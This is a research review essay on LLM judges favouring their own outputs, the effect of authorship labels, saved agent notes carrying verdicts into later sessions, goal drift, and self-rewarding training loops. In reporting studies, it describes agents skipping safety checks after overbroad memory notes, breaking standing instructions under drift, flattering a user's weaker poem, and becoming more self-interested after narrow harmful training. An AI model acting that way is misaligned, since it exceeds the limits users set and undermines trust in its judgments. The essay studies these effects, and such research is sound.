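*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of how raw preferences can wrongly suggest that a model favours itself. Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answers over those of Llama 3.1 70B in 52.3% of comparisons, while Llama picked Qwen's answers in 50.0%. A panel of three other strong models picked Qwen's answers even more often, in 54.5% of comparisons, so Qwen, if anything, slightly underrated its own answers.

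In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarize news articles. Each model then compared its own summaries with those by the other models and by people. It picked the better summary and, separately, tried to identify the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own with 73.5% accuracy. The researchers then trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, and only 500 examples brought both above 90%. Across the trained versions, the better a model recognized its own summaries, the more it preferred them.

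Panickssery and colleagues suspect that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, though they acknowledge that a correlation can't prove this. They also trained versions on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or number of vowels of two texts, and found the same relationship between recognition and preference. The link therefore holds beyond recognition training, but we would also expect this result if recognition and preference both depended on something else, such as how familiar a text's style is.

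They also argue, without relying on human ratings, that the models favored themselves. If two judges have the same taste and one picks its own summaries 60% of the time, the other should pick its own 40% of the time, for a total of 100%. The totals they found were above 100%. But a noisy judge can also produce this result. Llama 2 reversed its choice 89% of the time when the two summaries swapped places, so averaged over both orders, it would usually pick its own summaries close to 50% of the time, regardless of their quality. If GPT-4's summaries are better than Llama's in 70% of pairs and GPT-4 judges them correctly, the total is about 120% even though neither model favors itself.

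### Correcting for quality and for poor judging

Chen and colleagues correct for quality by subtracting the panel's verdict. If $w_{\text{judge}}$ is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer, and $w_{\text{panel}}$ is the share in which the panel picks that answer, the bias is

$$\text{DBG} = w_{\text{judge}} - w_{\text{panel}}.$$

On requests for general help, this score was 41.7 percentage points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model (0.5 billion parameters) and 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. Chen and colleagues conclude that larger models are fairer judges. But the smallest model's score may reflect an inability to judge the answers rather than favoritism. A judge that chose at random would pick its own answers 50% of the time. If the panel picked those answers only 8% of the time, which is plausible for such a small model up against Llama 3.1 70B, the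 random judge would score 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, correct for this as well. They look only at cases where the judge's own answer is the worse one, so that a vote for it is a mistake. They then replace that answer with another model's answer that is also worse than the alternative, and ask the judge again:

$$\Delta = P(\text{picks its own worse answer}) - P(\text{picks another model's worse answer}).$$

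A judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones makes both mistakes equally often, so its $\Delta$ is 0. Roytburg and colleagues calculated $\Delta$ from data that Chen and colleagues had released. The smallest Qwen2.5 model picked its own worse answer 49.8% of the time, but its $\Delta$ was −0.2 points. For the versions with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, $\Delta$ was 4.9, 9.2 and 11.9 points. The trend with size is therefore the opposite, since the larger Qwen models favor themselves more even though they judge better overall.

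Altogether, they repeated four earlier studies with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons, and found that poor judging accounts for 89.6% of the measured self-preference. That share is high partly because the original measure counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as bias, so even a judge choosing at random would score 50%. The remaining tenth is concentrated in certain models and tasks. On the MMLU knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer 62.0% of the time, which was 19.3 points more often than it picked other models' wrong answers. It might have done so because it believed its own wrong answer and not the others, but the researchers got consistent, though noisier, results when they used only rival answers that made the same mistake.

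The result reversed on the two sets of news articles that Panickssery and colleagues had used. GPT-4 picked its own worse summary in 49.2% of cases on one set and 47.2% on the other, but it picked other models' worse summaries 17.8 and 22.8 percentage points more often. These figures are based on only 59 and 104 summaries, and they depend on GPT-5's judgment of which summaries were worse. Still, they leave little reason to think that GPT-4 favored its own summaries because they were its own.

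Another way to control for quality is to compare only answers that are equally good. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score answers by 20 other models to 100 questions, and treated two answers as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They counted how often each model, acting as judge, picked its own answer in both orders of presentation. As a baseline, they used pairs in which neither answer was the judge's, designated one answer in each, and counted how often the judge picked it in both orders.

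Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against a baseline of 42.2%. Seven of the 20 models often failed to pick the better answer even when the gap in quality was large, so their figures mean little. Of the other 13, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three did neither.

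Yang and colleagues intend the baseline to remove general tastes in style, but it can't as they define it. It includes each pair twice, with each answer designated once. If every judge likes a certain answer, that answer raises the count when it is designated and lowers it when the other answer is, so its popularity cancels out. The baseline corrects for judges that pick by position. But if most judges like LongCat's answers more than GPT-5 and Gemini do, LongCat would get a high score without favoring itself. Similarly, many judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, may like Claude Sonnet 4.5's writing less than GPT-5 and Gemini do.

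### Telling a judge's own style from a shared taste

To test whether models favour their own text, researchers need to have several models judge each other's text as well as their own. The table below uses invented numbers to show how often each of three judges picks a text by model A, B or C over a text by a person.

| Text written by | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 80% | 70% |
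| Model B | 80% | 70% | 60% |
| Model C | 70% | 60% | 50% |

Judge A doesn't favor its own text, even though it picks that text 90% of the time and the other two models' text 80% and 70% of the time. Judges B and C also pick A's text most often, by the same margins, and judge A picks model-written text more often in general. The three cells where a model judges itself (90%, 70% and 50%) average 70%, and so do the other six. If each judge picked its own text 6 points more often, the first average would rise to 76% and the second would stay at 70%. This 6-point difference is the own-model premium.

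In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026), the general form is

$$y_{ij} = \mu + a_i + b_j + \gamma\,[i=j] + e_{ij},$$

where $y_{ij}$ is how often judge $j$ picks model $i$'s text, $\mu$ is the overall level, $a_i$ is the appeal of model $i$'s text to all judges, $b_j$ is judge $j$'s general liking for model-written text, and $e_{ij}$ is noise. The bracket is 1 when a model judges itself and 0 otherwise, so $\gamma$ is the own-model premium.

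Żatuchin applied this to data that Laurito and colleagues published in 2025. Five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 70B, each described the same products, research papers and films, then chose between a model's description and a person's. The models strongly preferred model-written text. All five picked GPT-4's product descriptions 77 to 95% of the time, while people picked them 36% of the time. The own-model premium was 1.3 points for products, −1.0 for papers, 5.4 for films and 1.9 overall. To test whether chance could explain this, Żatuchin recalculated the premium for all 120 ways of matching the five judges to the five models that wrote the descriptions. The overall premium was at least as large as the observed one in 17 of them (p = 0.14).

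The study would almost certainly have detected a premium of 5 points, but it could easily have missed one of 2 or 3. An ordinary regression on the individual choices would have found a highly significant premium. Żatuchin rejects that analysis because the table's cells differ about four times as much as random sampling would produce, so the individual choices are not independent evidence. Żatuchin runs a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, and notes that the question bears on that business. The data are public, so others can check the result. A larger limitation is that all five models are from 2024 or earlier.

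Position can also distort such comparisons. Llama 3.1 70B picked by position in 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions, but in only 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. It seemed biased against its own text by 19.5 points, but the gap nearly disappeared when Żatuchin counted only the items where it made the same choice in both orders.

Style could still play a role. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, the bias score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, describe a proposal by Wataoka and colleagues that judges favor text they find predictable. G. and Lindsey's measurements suggest that a model usually finds its own text predictable. If the proposal is right, a model would tend to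 favor its own text, but it would favor equally predictable text by anyone else just as much.

### Labels that say "yours" or "another's"

Chae and colleagues removed differences in writing style. They gave ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, a list of 200 one-sentence story elements and asked each model, 30 times, to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. The models then graded all 300 selections on a seven-point scale for qualities such as originality and coherence. Because every selection came from the same list, no model could recognize its own writing. The models still chose differently, and a simple classifier identified which model had made a selection half the time, compared with 10% by chance.

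Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own selections a higher average grade than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 did so by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections among the best. When the researchers left out two models that gave almost everything the same grade, and adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, the average advantage fell to 0.003 points. A separate analysis of all ten models also found no significant self-preference.

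This also tests whether a model favors its own earlier choices, at least in matters of taste. One might have expected some advantage even without favoritism, because each model chose the elements it considered most useful. Perhaps models apply different standards when choosing elements one at a time than when grading a finished set.

In a second experiment, the researchers paired one of a judge's own selections with another model's selection that the judge had graded nearly equally. They showed the judge each selection separately, sometimes labeled as "your own selection" and sometimes as the work of "another language model". The label affected the grade whether or not it was true. Selections scored 0.43 points higher on average when labeled as the judge's own, while their true source made a difference of only 0.02. All ten judges gave higher grades under the "own" label. Compared with unlabeled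 selections, six judges gave higher grades under the "own" label and lower grades under the "another" label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro mainly raised grades for work labeled as their own, and GPT-5.5 mainly lowered grades for work labeled as another model's.

When the researchers repeated the experiment with research proposals, graded on a ten-point scale, the "own" label raised the overall grade by 0.20 points and the novelty grade by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility grade by 0.12. The judges may have relied on their expectations of this author's work. That would be speaker inference, as with GPT-4o's essays about Putin, rather than favouritism towards the author.

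On contested opinions, telling a model that it wrote a statement can make it agree less. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models write 4,800 short statements on 24 topics, such as pandemic lockdowns, health care systems and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement, first with no author named and then with various true and false attributions. When no author was named, agreement averaged above 90% for both a model's own statements and the other models'. OpenAI's o3-mini and Mistral agreed slightly more with their own, but ratings this high left little room for favoritism to show.

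When told that they had written a statement, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral agreed with it less on average, and o3-mini agreed slightly more. In the clearest case, DeepSeek gave 50% agreement to two statements by Grok 2 that supported Taiwan's independence, but 0% when told that it had written them itself, on the grounds that the position contradicts the One-China policy. Its agreement with another such statement also fell from 85% to 0% when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China".

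Germani and Spitale think that the models infer what view the named author should hold and grade the statement by that standard. If so, a model told "you wrote this" judges whether the statement fits the character it is playing, and gives it a lower grade if it doesn't. Labels would then help a model keep its expressed views consistent with that character, but would not help it defend whatever it had said first.

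### A model's own verdicts on moral questions

Testing whether a model favors its own verdicts is harder than it looks, because a model will usually agree with itself. Suppose a model calls a certain act wrong in 80% of its runs, and another model does so in 40%. The first model then grades verdicts from both, and gives a high grade whenever the verdict matches the one it would reach that time. The chance of a match with one of its own earlier verdicts is

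$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 68\%,$$

and the chance of a match with one of the other model's verdicts is $0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 44\%$. The judge seems to favor its own verdicts by 24 points, but it treats every author in exactly the same way.

Żatuchin found this problem in an older data set by Tan and colleagues, in which four models answered factual questions from two passages, one retrieved from a collection and one written by a model. The own-model premium there was 14.8 points, far larger than any in Laurito and colleagues' data. A passage that a model writes from memory repeats the answer the model would give anyway, so the data can't show whether the model prefers the passage because it wrote it or because it agrees with it. A model's moral argument repeats its moral view in the same way.

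Few studies directly test how models grade their own moral verdicts. The closest, *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026), found that models rated an option higher after choosing it on multiple-choice questions, including ethics questions. In other tests, just telling a model that it was the author had little effect. Chen and Risen argued that in experiments on people, noisy first ratings can produce such a rise even if choosing changes nothing, and their objection may apply here too. The ethics questions also came from a benchmark with an answer key, so many probably had clear answers.

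Other studies of moral judgment avoid the question by design. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) had 20 models rate the morality of various topics in different countries and explain their reasoning, and the other 19 models checked each explanation. Excluding the model that wrote the explanation is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the study can't test whether models favour their own output.

Close cases would make a better test. If a model calls an act wrong in half of its runs, it has a 50% chance of matching any earlier verdict, regardless of who gave it, so ordinary agreement wouldn't be mistaken for favoritism. Several models could each write arguments for both verdicts on such dilemmas, then grade all the arguments in new conversations without labels naming the author. A table like the one above would show whether any model gives its own arguments extra credit. Repeating the grading with true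 and false labels would show how much of any effect comes from the label alone.

Such a test may well find nothing when the labels are absent, because a close verdict does not carry over to other conversations by itself. Training on the model's own grades is one way it could. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes training in which a model graded its own moral arguments, and acknowledges that the model may have favored arguments that were familiar to it.

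## Can an effect that lasts one conversation be made to last?

A verdict can outlast its conversation in two ways. Software can save it as text and load that text into a later conversation, in which case the effect ends if the text is deleted. Training can also build the verdict into the weights, where the change remains.

### Saved text

Many agents now write notes to themselves, which the software loads at the start of later sessions. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, had models write such notes during harmless sessions and then tested them on different tasks. In one experiment, a model did a minor coding chore, such as deleting an out-of-date to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it to stop asking, and the model made a note of this. In a new session, it was given a high-stakes request that a careful agent would check first. Claude Sonnet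 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped the check less than 1% of the time without a note, but with one, Sonnet skipped it in 66 to 81% of runs and Opus in 35 to 58%, depending on the type of task.

Of 599 notes that were rated, 93% were broader than the user's instruction behind them. On tasks with a single item to decide, notes led to 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions as the full transcript of the chore did. Much of the effect therefore arises when the model turns one episode into a rule. The transcripts alone still had some effect, so models also generalize too far when they read an accurate record.

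Two other kinds of note changed how models judged people's work. Notes about kindness came from sessions in which a user described a painful event and asked for kindness, and notes about rigor came from sessions in which a user complained that lax feedback had let errors through. When Claude Sonnet 5 compared pairs of poems, the weaker of which was supposedly the user's, it preferred the weaker poem 52.5% of the time without a note and 84.0% of the time with a note about kindness. Notes about rigor led Opus 4.7 to find flaws in about 60% of sound arguments, up from about 1%.

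Choosing the better poem is a value judgment, so this is good evidence that an early session can sway later ones. It doesn't yet show an order effect, because the two kinds of note came from different sessions and the researchers tested them separately. A test for an order effect would load both notes, in each order, and see which has more influence.

Agents also tend to trust saved text too much. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) describes agents with an out-of-date note and a limited number of checks. Their decisions matched the current record in only 38 of 150 cases. When the researchers moved one of those checks to the record that mattered, 147 did. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) found that biased memories changed the settings agents chose when using software tools, while neutral memories hardly did. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) follows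 personal agents that accept a user's claim, save it and reuse it in later chats.

Summaries can erase a verdict as well as preserve it. When a conversation grows too long for the model's context, the software often replaces the earlier part with a summary. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) put 20 deliberately unusual project requirements through repeated summaries, and only 46% survived three rounds. The rest tended to revert to common defaults. A verdict that departs from a model's usual view might be lost in the same way. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that repeated rewriting can turn a mild preference into a strong one, but gives only an illustrative example. The closest measured evidence is the overbroad notes in the study by Liang and colleagues.

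During a long task, an agent's earlier decisions stay in its context even if it keeps no notes. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) told models to maximize a simulated fund's profits while messages urged them to cut emissions. Every model except GPT-4o mini kept to its goal for 30 steps. The researchers then had the other models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini went back to pursuing profits. In another test, each model pursued profits for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its instructions to favor low emissions. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profits. Qwen3-235B continued both its own earlier decisions and another model's, which fits continuing the text in its context better than commitment to its own answers.

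The direction of drift also depends on values the model already has. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row, with a standing instruction that favored one value and code comments that argued for another. When told to put efficiency above security, GPT-5 mini was breaking the instruction in every run by the ninth request. It drifted little when the instruction favored security. If this is typical, a long run would more often strengthen a model's existing leanings than lock in whichever verdict came first.

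Some measurements show little change. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) compared the values of simulated people in their first two conversations with their values over the whole history. By a strict measure, 1.9% of GPT-4o's characters changed and 6.4% of Gemma-4-E4B's, although the group as a whole ended up with different values from those the researchers had assigned. *Layered Mutability* (2026) found that memory added little to the effect of editing an agent's instructions. For GPT-4o mini, memory raised the distance from the agent's original wording only from 0.774 to 0.829. This is weak evidence about verdicts, because the edit had already changed most of the wording.

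### How a model's judgments become training data

Reinforcement learning for chat models can use AI feedback, in which a model's judgments replace some human ratings. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a well-known version developed at Anthropic and guided by a short list of written principles called a constitution.

In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer in light of one principle, and rewrites it. It can repeat the critique and revision several times with other principles. The researchers then train a model on the original request paired with the rewritten answer, leaving out the draft and the critique. This step can make an effect of the context last. The model revises with its draft and the critique in view, so it may keep too much of the draft, or the critique may push it too far. If either happens, the researchers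 are training a model to give the resulting answer to the request alone.

In the second stage, the trained model writes two answers to each request. A feedback model reads them as options (A) and (B), together with a principle drawn at random from 16, and the probabilities it gives to the two letters become the label. Bai and colleagues train a preference model on these labels and use its scores as the reward. If the feedback model tends to favor one letter, that tendency could affect the labels. Bai and colleagues vary the principle but do not describe showing each pair in both orders. If the answers are ordered arbitrarily, the tendency adds noise to the labels without favoring either verdict.

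Bai and colleagues also ran into something close to commitment, in which a model's own earlier text made its later judgment more confident. When the feedback model reasoned before choosing, its reasoning usually named a winner, so the probabilities of the answer letters came out near 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers fixed this by limiting the probabilities to between 40 and 60%.

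Position effects in judge models can be very large. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a judge whose accuracy on one test was 75.8% with the answers in one order and 29.6% in the other. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a judge that favored the first answer in about three quarters of pairs. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) also found position bias in AI feedback, especially from smaller models, and corrected for it by judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results.

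In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had a model score its own answers one at a time, instead of having a separate judge compare them side by side. The model, based on Llama 2 70B, writes four answers to a request, scores each one three times from 0 to 5, and averages each answer's scores. The best and worst answers form a training pair, and the newly trained model writes and scores the next set. Position in a list can't affect these labels, but the model writes a short justification before each score, so an early remark could still shift the score. The model may also give a higher score to an answer whose verdict it agrees with.

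Such methods are in use for current models. In its January 2026 post on Claude's constitution, Anthropic writes that Claude helps make its own training data, including rankings of possible responses, which can be used to train future versions. The post does not explain how Claude ranks the responses.

### A toy loop

A small calculation shows when such a loop would amplify a lean. Suppose a model gives verdict $V$ on a close dilemma in a share $p$ of its answers. For each training example, it writes two answers and a judge keeps one. With probability $p^2$ both answers say $V$, so the judge has to keep a $V$. With probability $2p(1-p)$ they differ, and the judge keeps $V$ with probability $q$. If the trained model then gives $V$ exactly as often as the kept answers do, its new share is

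$$p' = p^2 + 2p(1-p)q = p + p(1-p)(2q-1).$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is largest when the answers are evenly split, and $2q-1$ measures how far the judge leans toward $V$.

Now let the model be its own judge. If it has no firm view, it will side with $V$ in about a share $p$ of its judgments, so $q = p$. This doesn't require a preference for its own writing, only agreement with its own verdicts. The formula becomes

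$$p' = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The theory in *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives the same result. It defines the reward for an answer as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives that answer. For two bare verdicts, the difference in reward is the log-odds of $V$, which the logistic function commonly used in preference training converts back into $p$.

The table shows the share of $V$ after one, two and seven rounds.

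| Judge | Starting from 45% | Starting from 55% |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself ($q = p$) | 42.5%, 38.9%, 1.7% | 57.5%, 61.1%, 98.3% |
| Neutral outsider ($q = 0.5$) | 45% throughout | 55% throughout |
| Outsider who leans toward $V$ ($q = 0.6$) | 50%, 55%, 77% | 60%, 65%, 84% |
| Judge who picks the first answer 90% of the time, with $V$ always first ($q = 0.9$) | 65%, 83%, over 99% | 75%, 90%, over 99% |

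Only the self-judging model ends up in opposite places depending on where it starts. A biased outside judge moves the model in the same direction from either starting point, so the result depends on the judge rather than the starting point. Outside judges are often biased. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) found that models trained to score answers kept value biases from their base models, in one case after training on more than 630,000 human preferences.

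Putting the two answers in random order fixes the problem in the last row. The judge then keeps $V$ 90% of the time when $V$ comes first and 10% when it comes second, so $q$ is 0.5 and the push disappears. Averaging over both orders also removes the push, and it identifies the pairs on which the judge has no real preference. Neither method helps with the first row, because a judge that agrees with $V$ agrees with it in either position.

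An order effect could still decide the outcome in the first row by setting the starting point. Suppose a model advises acting 55% of the time when the reason in favor comes last, and 45% when the objection does. Seven rounds would take the model to about 2% if the training data always put the objection last, and to 98% if they always put the reason in favor last. Mixing both orders would bring the start to 50%, but that balance is unstable. Near 50%, each round multiplies the distance from 50% by 1.5, and with only 100 kept answers per dilemma, chance alone typically moves the share by about 5 points in the first round.

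Real training is less extreme than this, because developers usually keep the new model close to the old one. Suppose half of each round's training set comes from the original model's answers. A rate that starts at 55% then settles at about 60% instead of rising to 98%. The loop runs away only if the original model supplies less than about a third of the data.

### What real loops have done

A small independent project from 2026 ran a loop much like the toy one. It first trained Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B to prefer risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers per prompt, a judge kept two, and the model trained on those. The share of risky choices, or a score for insecure code, then moved close to the average of the kept answers. Two measurements from the first round predicted the end of a run fairly well: how varied the answers were, which corresponds to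 $p(1-p)$, and how closely the judge's preferences tracked the value in question, which corresponds to $2q-1$. The predictions were off by an average of 0.118 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.431 when assuming no change.

Some runs that differed only in their random seed went in opposite directions, as the toy loop predicts for close cases. The judge's agreement with the value changed during the runs because training kept changing the answers the judge compared. When the project replaced the judge with one that always chose the least risky answer, a run that had climbed almost to the top of the scale reversed. So a value that a loop has strengthened isn't necessarily permanent. The loops were short, the models were small, and the runs involved gambling and insecure code rather than moral dilemmas.

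Surveys of larger efforts describe similar risks. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which political bias grew over repeated training cycles, and other work in which self-rewarding loops strengthened a model's preference for its own output. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) concludes that such loops do not stabilize themselves even on tasks with checkable answers.

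The closest experiment on moral questions is in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, a Google DeepMind paper. The researchers trained Gemma-4 4B on 156 dilemmas from classic novels. For each prompt, the model wrote eight arguments from an assigned ethical theory, then compared all 28 pairs in both orders. The researchers counted a tie when the winner changed with the order, so position effects could not decide a comparison.

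After training, the model's verdicts on ambiguous dilemmas from another benchmark changed with the order of the options in 6.6% of cases, down from 14.3%. This is a lasting reduction in the order effect, but it seems shallow. With four worked examples in its context, the untrained model changed its verdict in only 2.1% of cases. The trained model accepted users' framing more often, and its accuracy at identifying the morals of fables fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. When it judged other people's arguments, 38.5% of its preferences changed with the order, up from 29.9%. The model was rewarded for good arguments under an assigned theory, so the experiment doesn't test whether its own verdicts would drift toward one side.

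A more optimistic account treats self-improvement as a search for answers that fit together. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that a model would give all of them, each conditioned on the ones before:

$$\chi = \sum_n \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \dots, a_{n-1}).$$

In their example, a model expects people to put mayonnaise on burgers 30% of the time, mustard 35% and something else 35%. People who put mayonnaise on burgers always put it on fries too, while mustard users split evenly between ketchup and other sauces for their fries. The most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both, with a probability of 30%, compared with 17.5% for mustard and ketchup. A model that answered the burger question first and gave its most likely answer would never find that pair.

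Qiu and colleagues avoid this problem by revisiting answers. Their method picks a question at random, answers it again with all the other current answers in view, and repeats. They prove that, under mild conditions, the process eventually samples from the same distribution whatever answers it began with. In practice, it can take a very long time to escape a bad start, and it sometimes collapsed onto a narrow set of answers. They reduced this by drawing half of the new answers from the original context, much like keeping the original model's answers in the toy loop. With that change, a small Llama model went from 24.9% to 35.6% correct on 100 school mathematics problems.

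There are two reasons not to expect the same of moral verdicts in a training loop. First, the proof assumes that the order of the model's examples makes no difference. Qiu and colleagues say this holds only approximately for text in the context and for fine-tuning, and they expect the error to be small when examples are well mixed. The largest order effects that Kang measured clearly violate the assumption. Second, in the proof, the model stays fixed while the answers change. When a loop trains on its answers, the weights change too, and there may be no original distribution to return to.

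### Traits that travel through unrelated data

Training can also pass on a trait that is never mentioned in the data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts how Cloud and colleagues told a model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Another model trained only on those numbers sometimes showed a preference for cats too. Cloud and colleagues found this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in GPT-4o, the GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

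In a self-training loop, then, filtering out text about a verdict might not keep the verdict from spreading. But the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of all the weights. If that is right, other training methods may not pass traits on in this way. The cat experiment also began with an instruction that shaped everything the model wrote, whereas a slight lean on one dilemma would affect its text much less, if at all.

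The effects of narrow training can also spread more visibly. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, trained two small models on medical advice, part of which was subtly harmful. The models became more self-interested and more willing to help with harmful requests. Training a model on verdicts about one kind of dilemma might similarly affect its answers to others, though harmful advice is a much stronger signal than a split decision about sweatshop goods.

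### Has anyone followed an order effect into the weights?

Researchers have measured order effects in the context and value change in training loops, but no one seems to have trained a model on verdicts produced by an order effect and checked whether it still leans the same way when the original order is gone.

Researchers could test this fairly easily by collecting a model's verdicts on several hundred close dilemmas, once with the reason in favor last and once with the objection last. They would train one copy of the model on each set of verdicts, randomizing the order of the reasons in the training prompts so that the original order could affect training only through the verdicts. Both copies would then judge new dilemmas in new conversations. If one copy advised acting 60% of the time and the other 40%, about 95 independent answers from each would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.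 Running each copy through a self-judging loop would show whether the gap grows, as the toy model predicts, or closes.

Kaplan's results suggest testing the copies with reasoning both on and off. With reasoning on, a small Qwen model answered like one trained only on correct advice, even when up to three quarters of its training data was harmful. With reasoning off, its answers shifted steadily as the harmful share grew.

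## Does the order of training leave a lasting mark on a model's values?

Developers usually post-train a model in several stages, each starting from the weights the previous stage produced. An early stage can therefore affect what the model learns in a later one. Training is path dependent if the finished model depends on the order of the stages, and not only on the starting weights and the total data used.

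Most of the evidence concerns three training methods. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of the answers in its training examples. If 70% of the examples give one answer to a question, the model should learn to give that answer about 70% of the time.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, one marked as better, and raises the probability of the better one relative to the other. It compares both probabilities with those of a frozen copy of the model from the start of the DPO stage, which tends to keep the model close to where it started.

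Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and receives a score for each. GRPO reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a prompt when all its answers are the same.

### Training on a mixture of opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) combined these methods in different orders. They used survey questions from the Pew Research Center, so their results concern opinions, not moral dilemmas. They kept only questions on which two groups' most common answers fell on opposite sides of the scale. The pairs were Democrats and Republicans (200 questions), college graduates and people with at most a high school education (156), and evangelical Protestants and everyone else (104).

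The researchers reworded half of the questions in 25 ways each to make training data, and held out the other half to test whether a leaning would spread to new questions. They built eleven versions of the training data, in which the share of examples with the first group's answer rose from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The remaining examples gave the second group's answer.

Three base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2) went through five sequences of training stages. Every sequence began with SFT, and some continued with DPO, GRPO or both. The earlier stages used a balanced mixture, and the last used one of the eleven.

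To measure the result, Liu and colleagues counted the questions on which the model's most probable answer matched the first group's ($n_1$) or the second group's ($n_2$). The agreement score for a mixture with share $p$ is

$$\text{Agr}(p) = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2},$$

and 0.5 means equal agreement with both groups. The amplification score is how much further the model leans than its data. It is $\text{Agr}(p) - p$ when $p$ is above 0.5 and $p - \text{Agr}(p)$ when $p$ is below 0.5. For example, if 70% of the examples give the Democratic answer and the model sides with Democrats on 85% of the questions, the score is 15 points. The table averages the scores for reworded questions over the three models and three pairs of groups. The largest possible average is 25.

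| Sequence of stages | Average amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| SFT | 15.4 |
| SFT, then DPO | 16.5 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 8.9 |
| SFT, DPO, then GRPO | 4.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, then DPO | 12.9 |

On questions not in the training data, the models shifted in the same direction but less, and the shift leveled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the examples.

A model could show amplification even if it reproduced the proportions in its training data exactly. Suppose that 70% of the examples for every question give the Democratic answer, and that the model learns to give that answer a probability of 70%. Because the score counts only the most probable answer, the model would agree with Democrats on every question, and its amplification would be 30 points. If sampled at temperature 1, it would still give the Republican answer 30% of the time.

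Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis with the models' full probabilities. Amplification remained but was smaller, and it fell most after SFT. This second score has a similar problem. It measures whether a model is closer to one group's actual distribution of answers or the other's, and the two groups often answer alike. If 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose an option, a model that gives it a 70% probability exceeds the Democrats' share, so it gets the maximum score. The amplification therefore shows that the models learned the majority view in their data, but it is weak evidence that they exaggerated it.

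### Swapping DPO and GRPO

Training with DPO and then GRPO produced less amplification than the reverse order in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so sure of its answers that GRPO can then change little.

Their figures for the models' confidence allow a rough check. On a question with two options, the average confidence after balanced SFT corresponds to a probability of at most 79% for the preferred answer, and after a balanced DPO stage to about 95%. GRPO drew eight answers at a temperature of 0.7, which makes the preferred answer even more likely. All eight answers would be identical in less than a third of cases after SFT, but in about 89% after DPO. So amplification was probably low with GRPO last because that stage taught the models little, not because it taught them to reflect the data more accurately.

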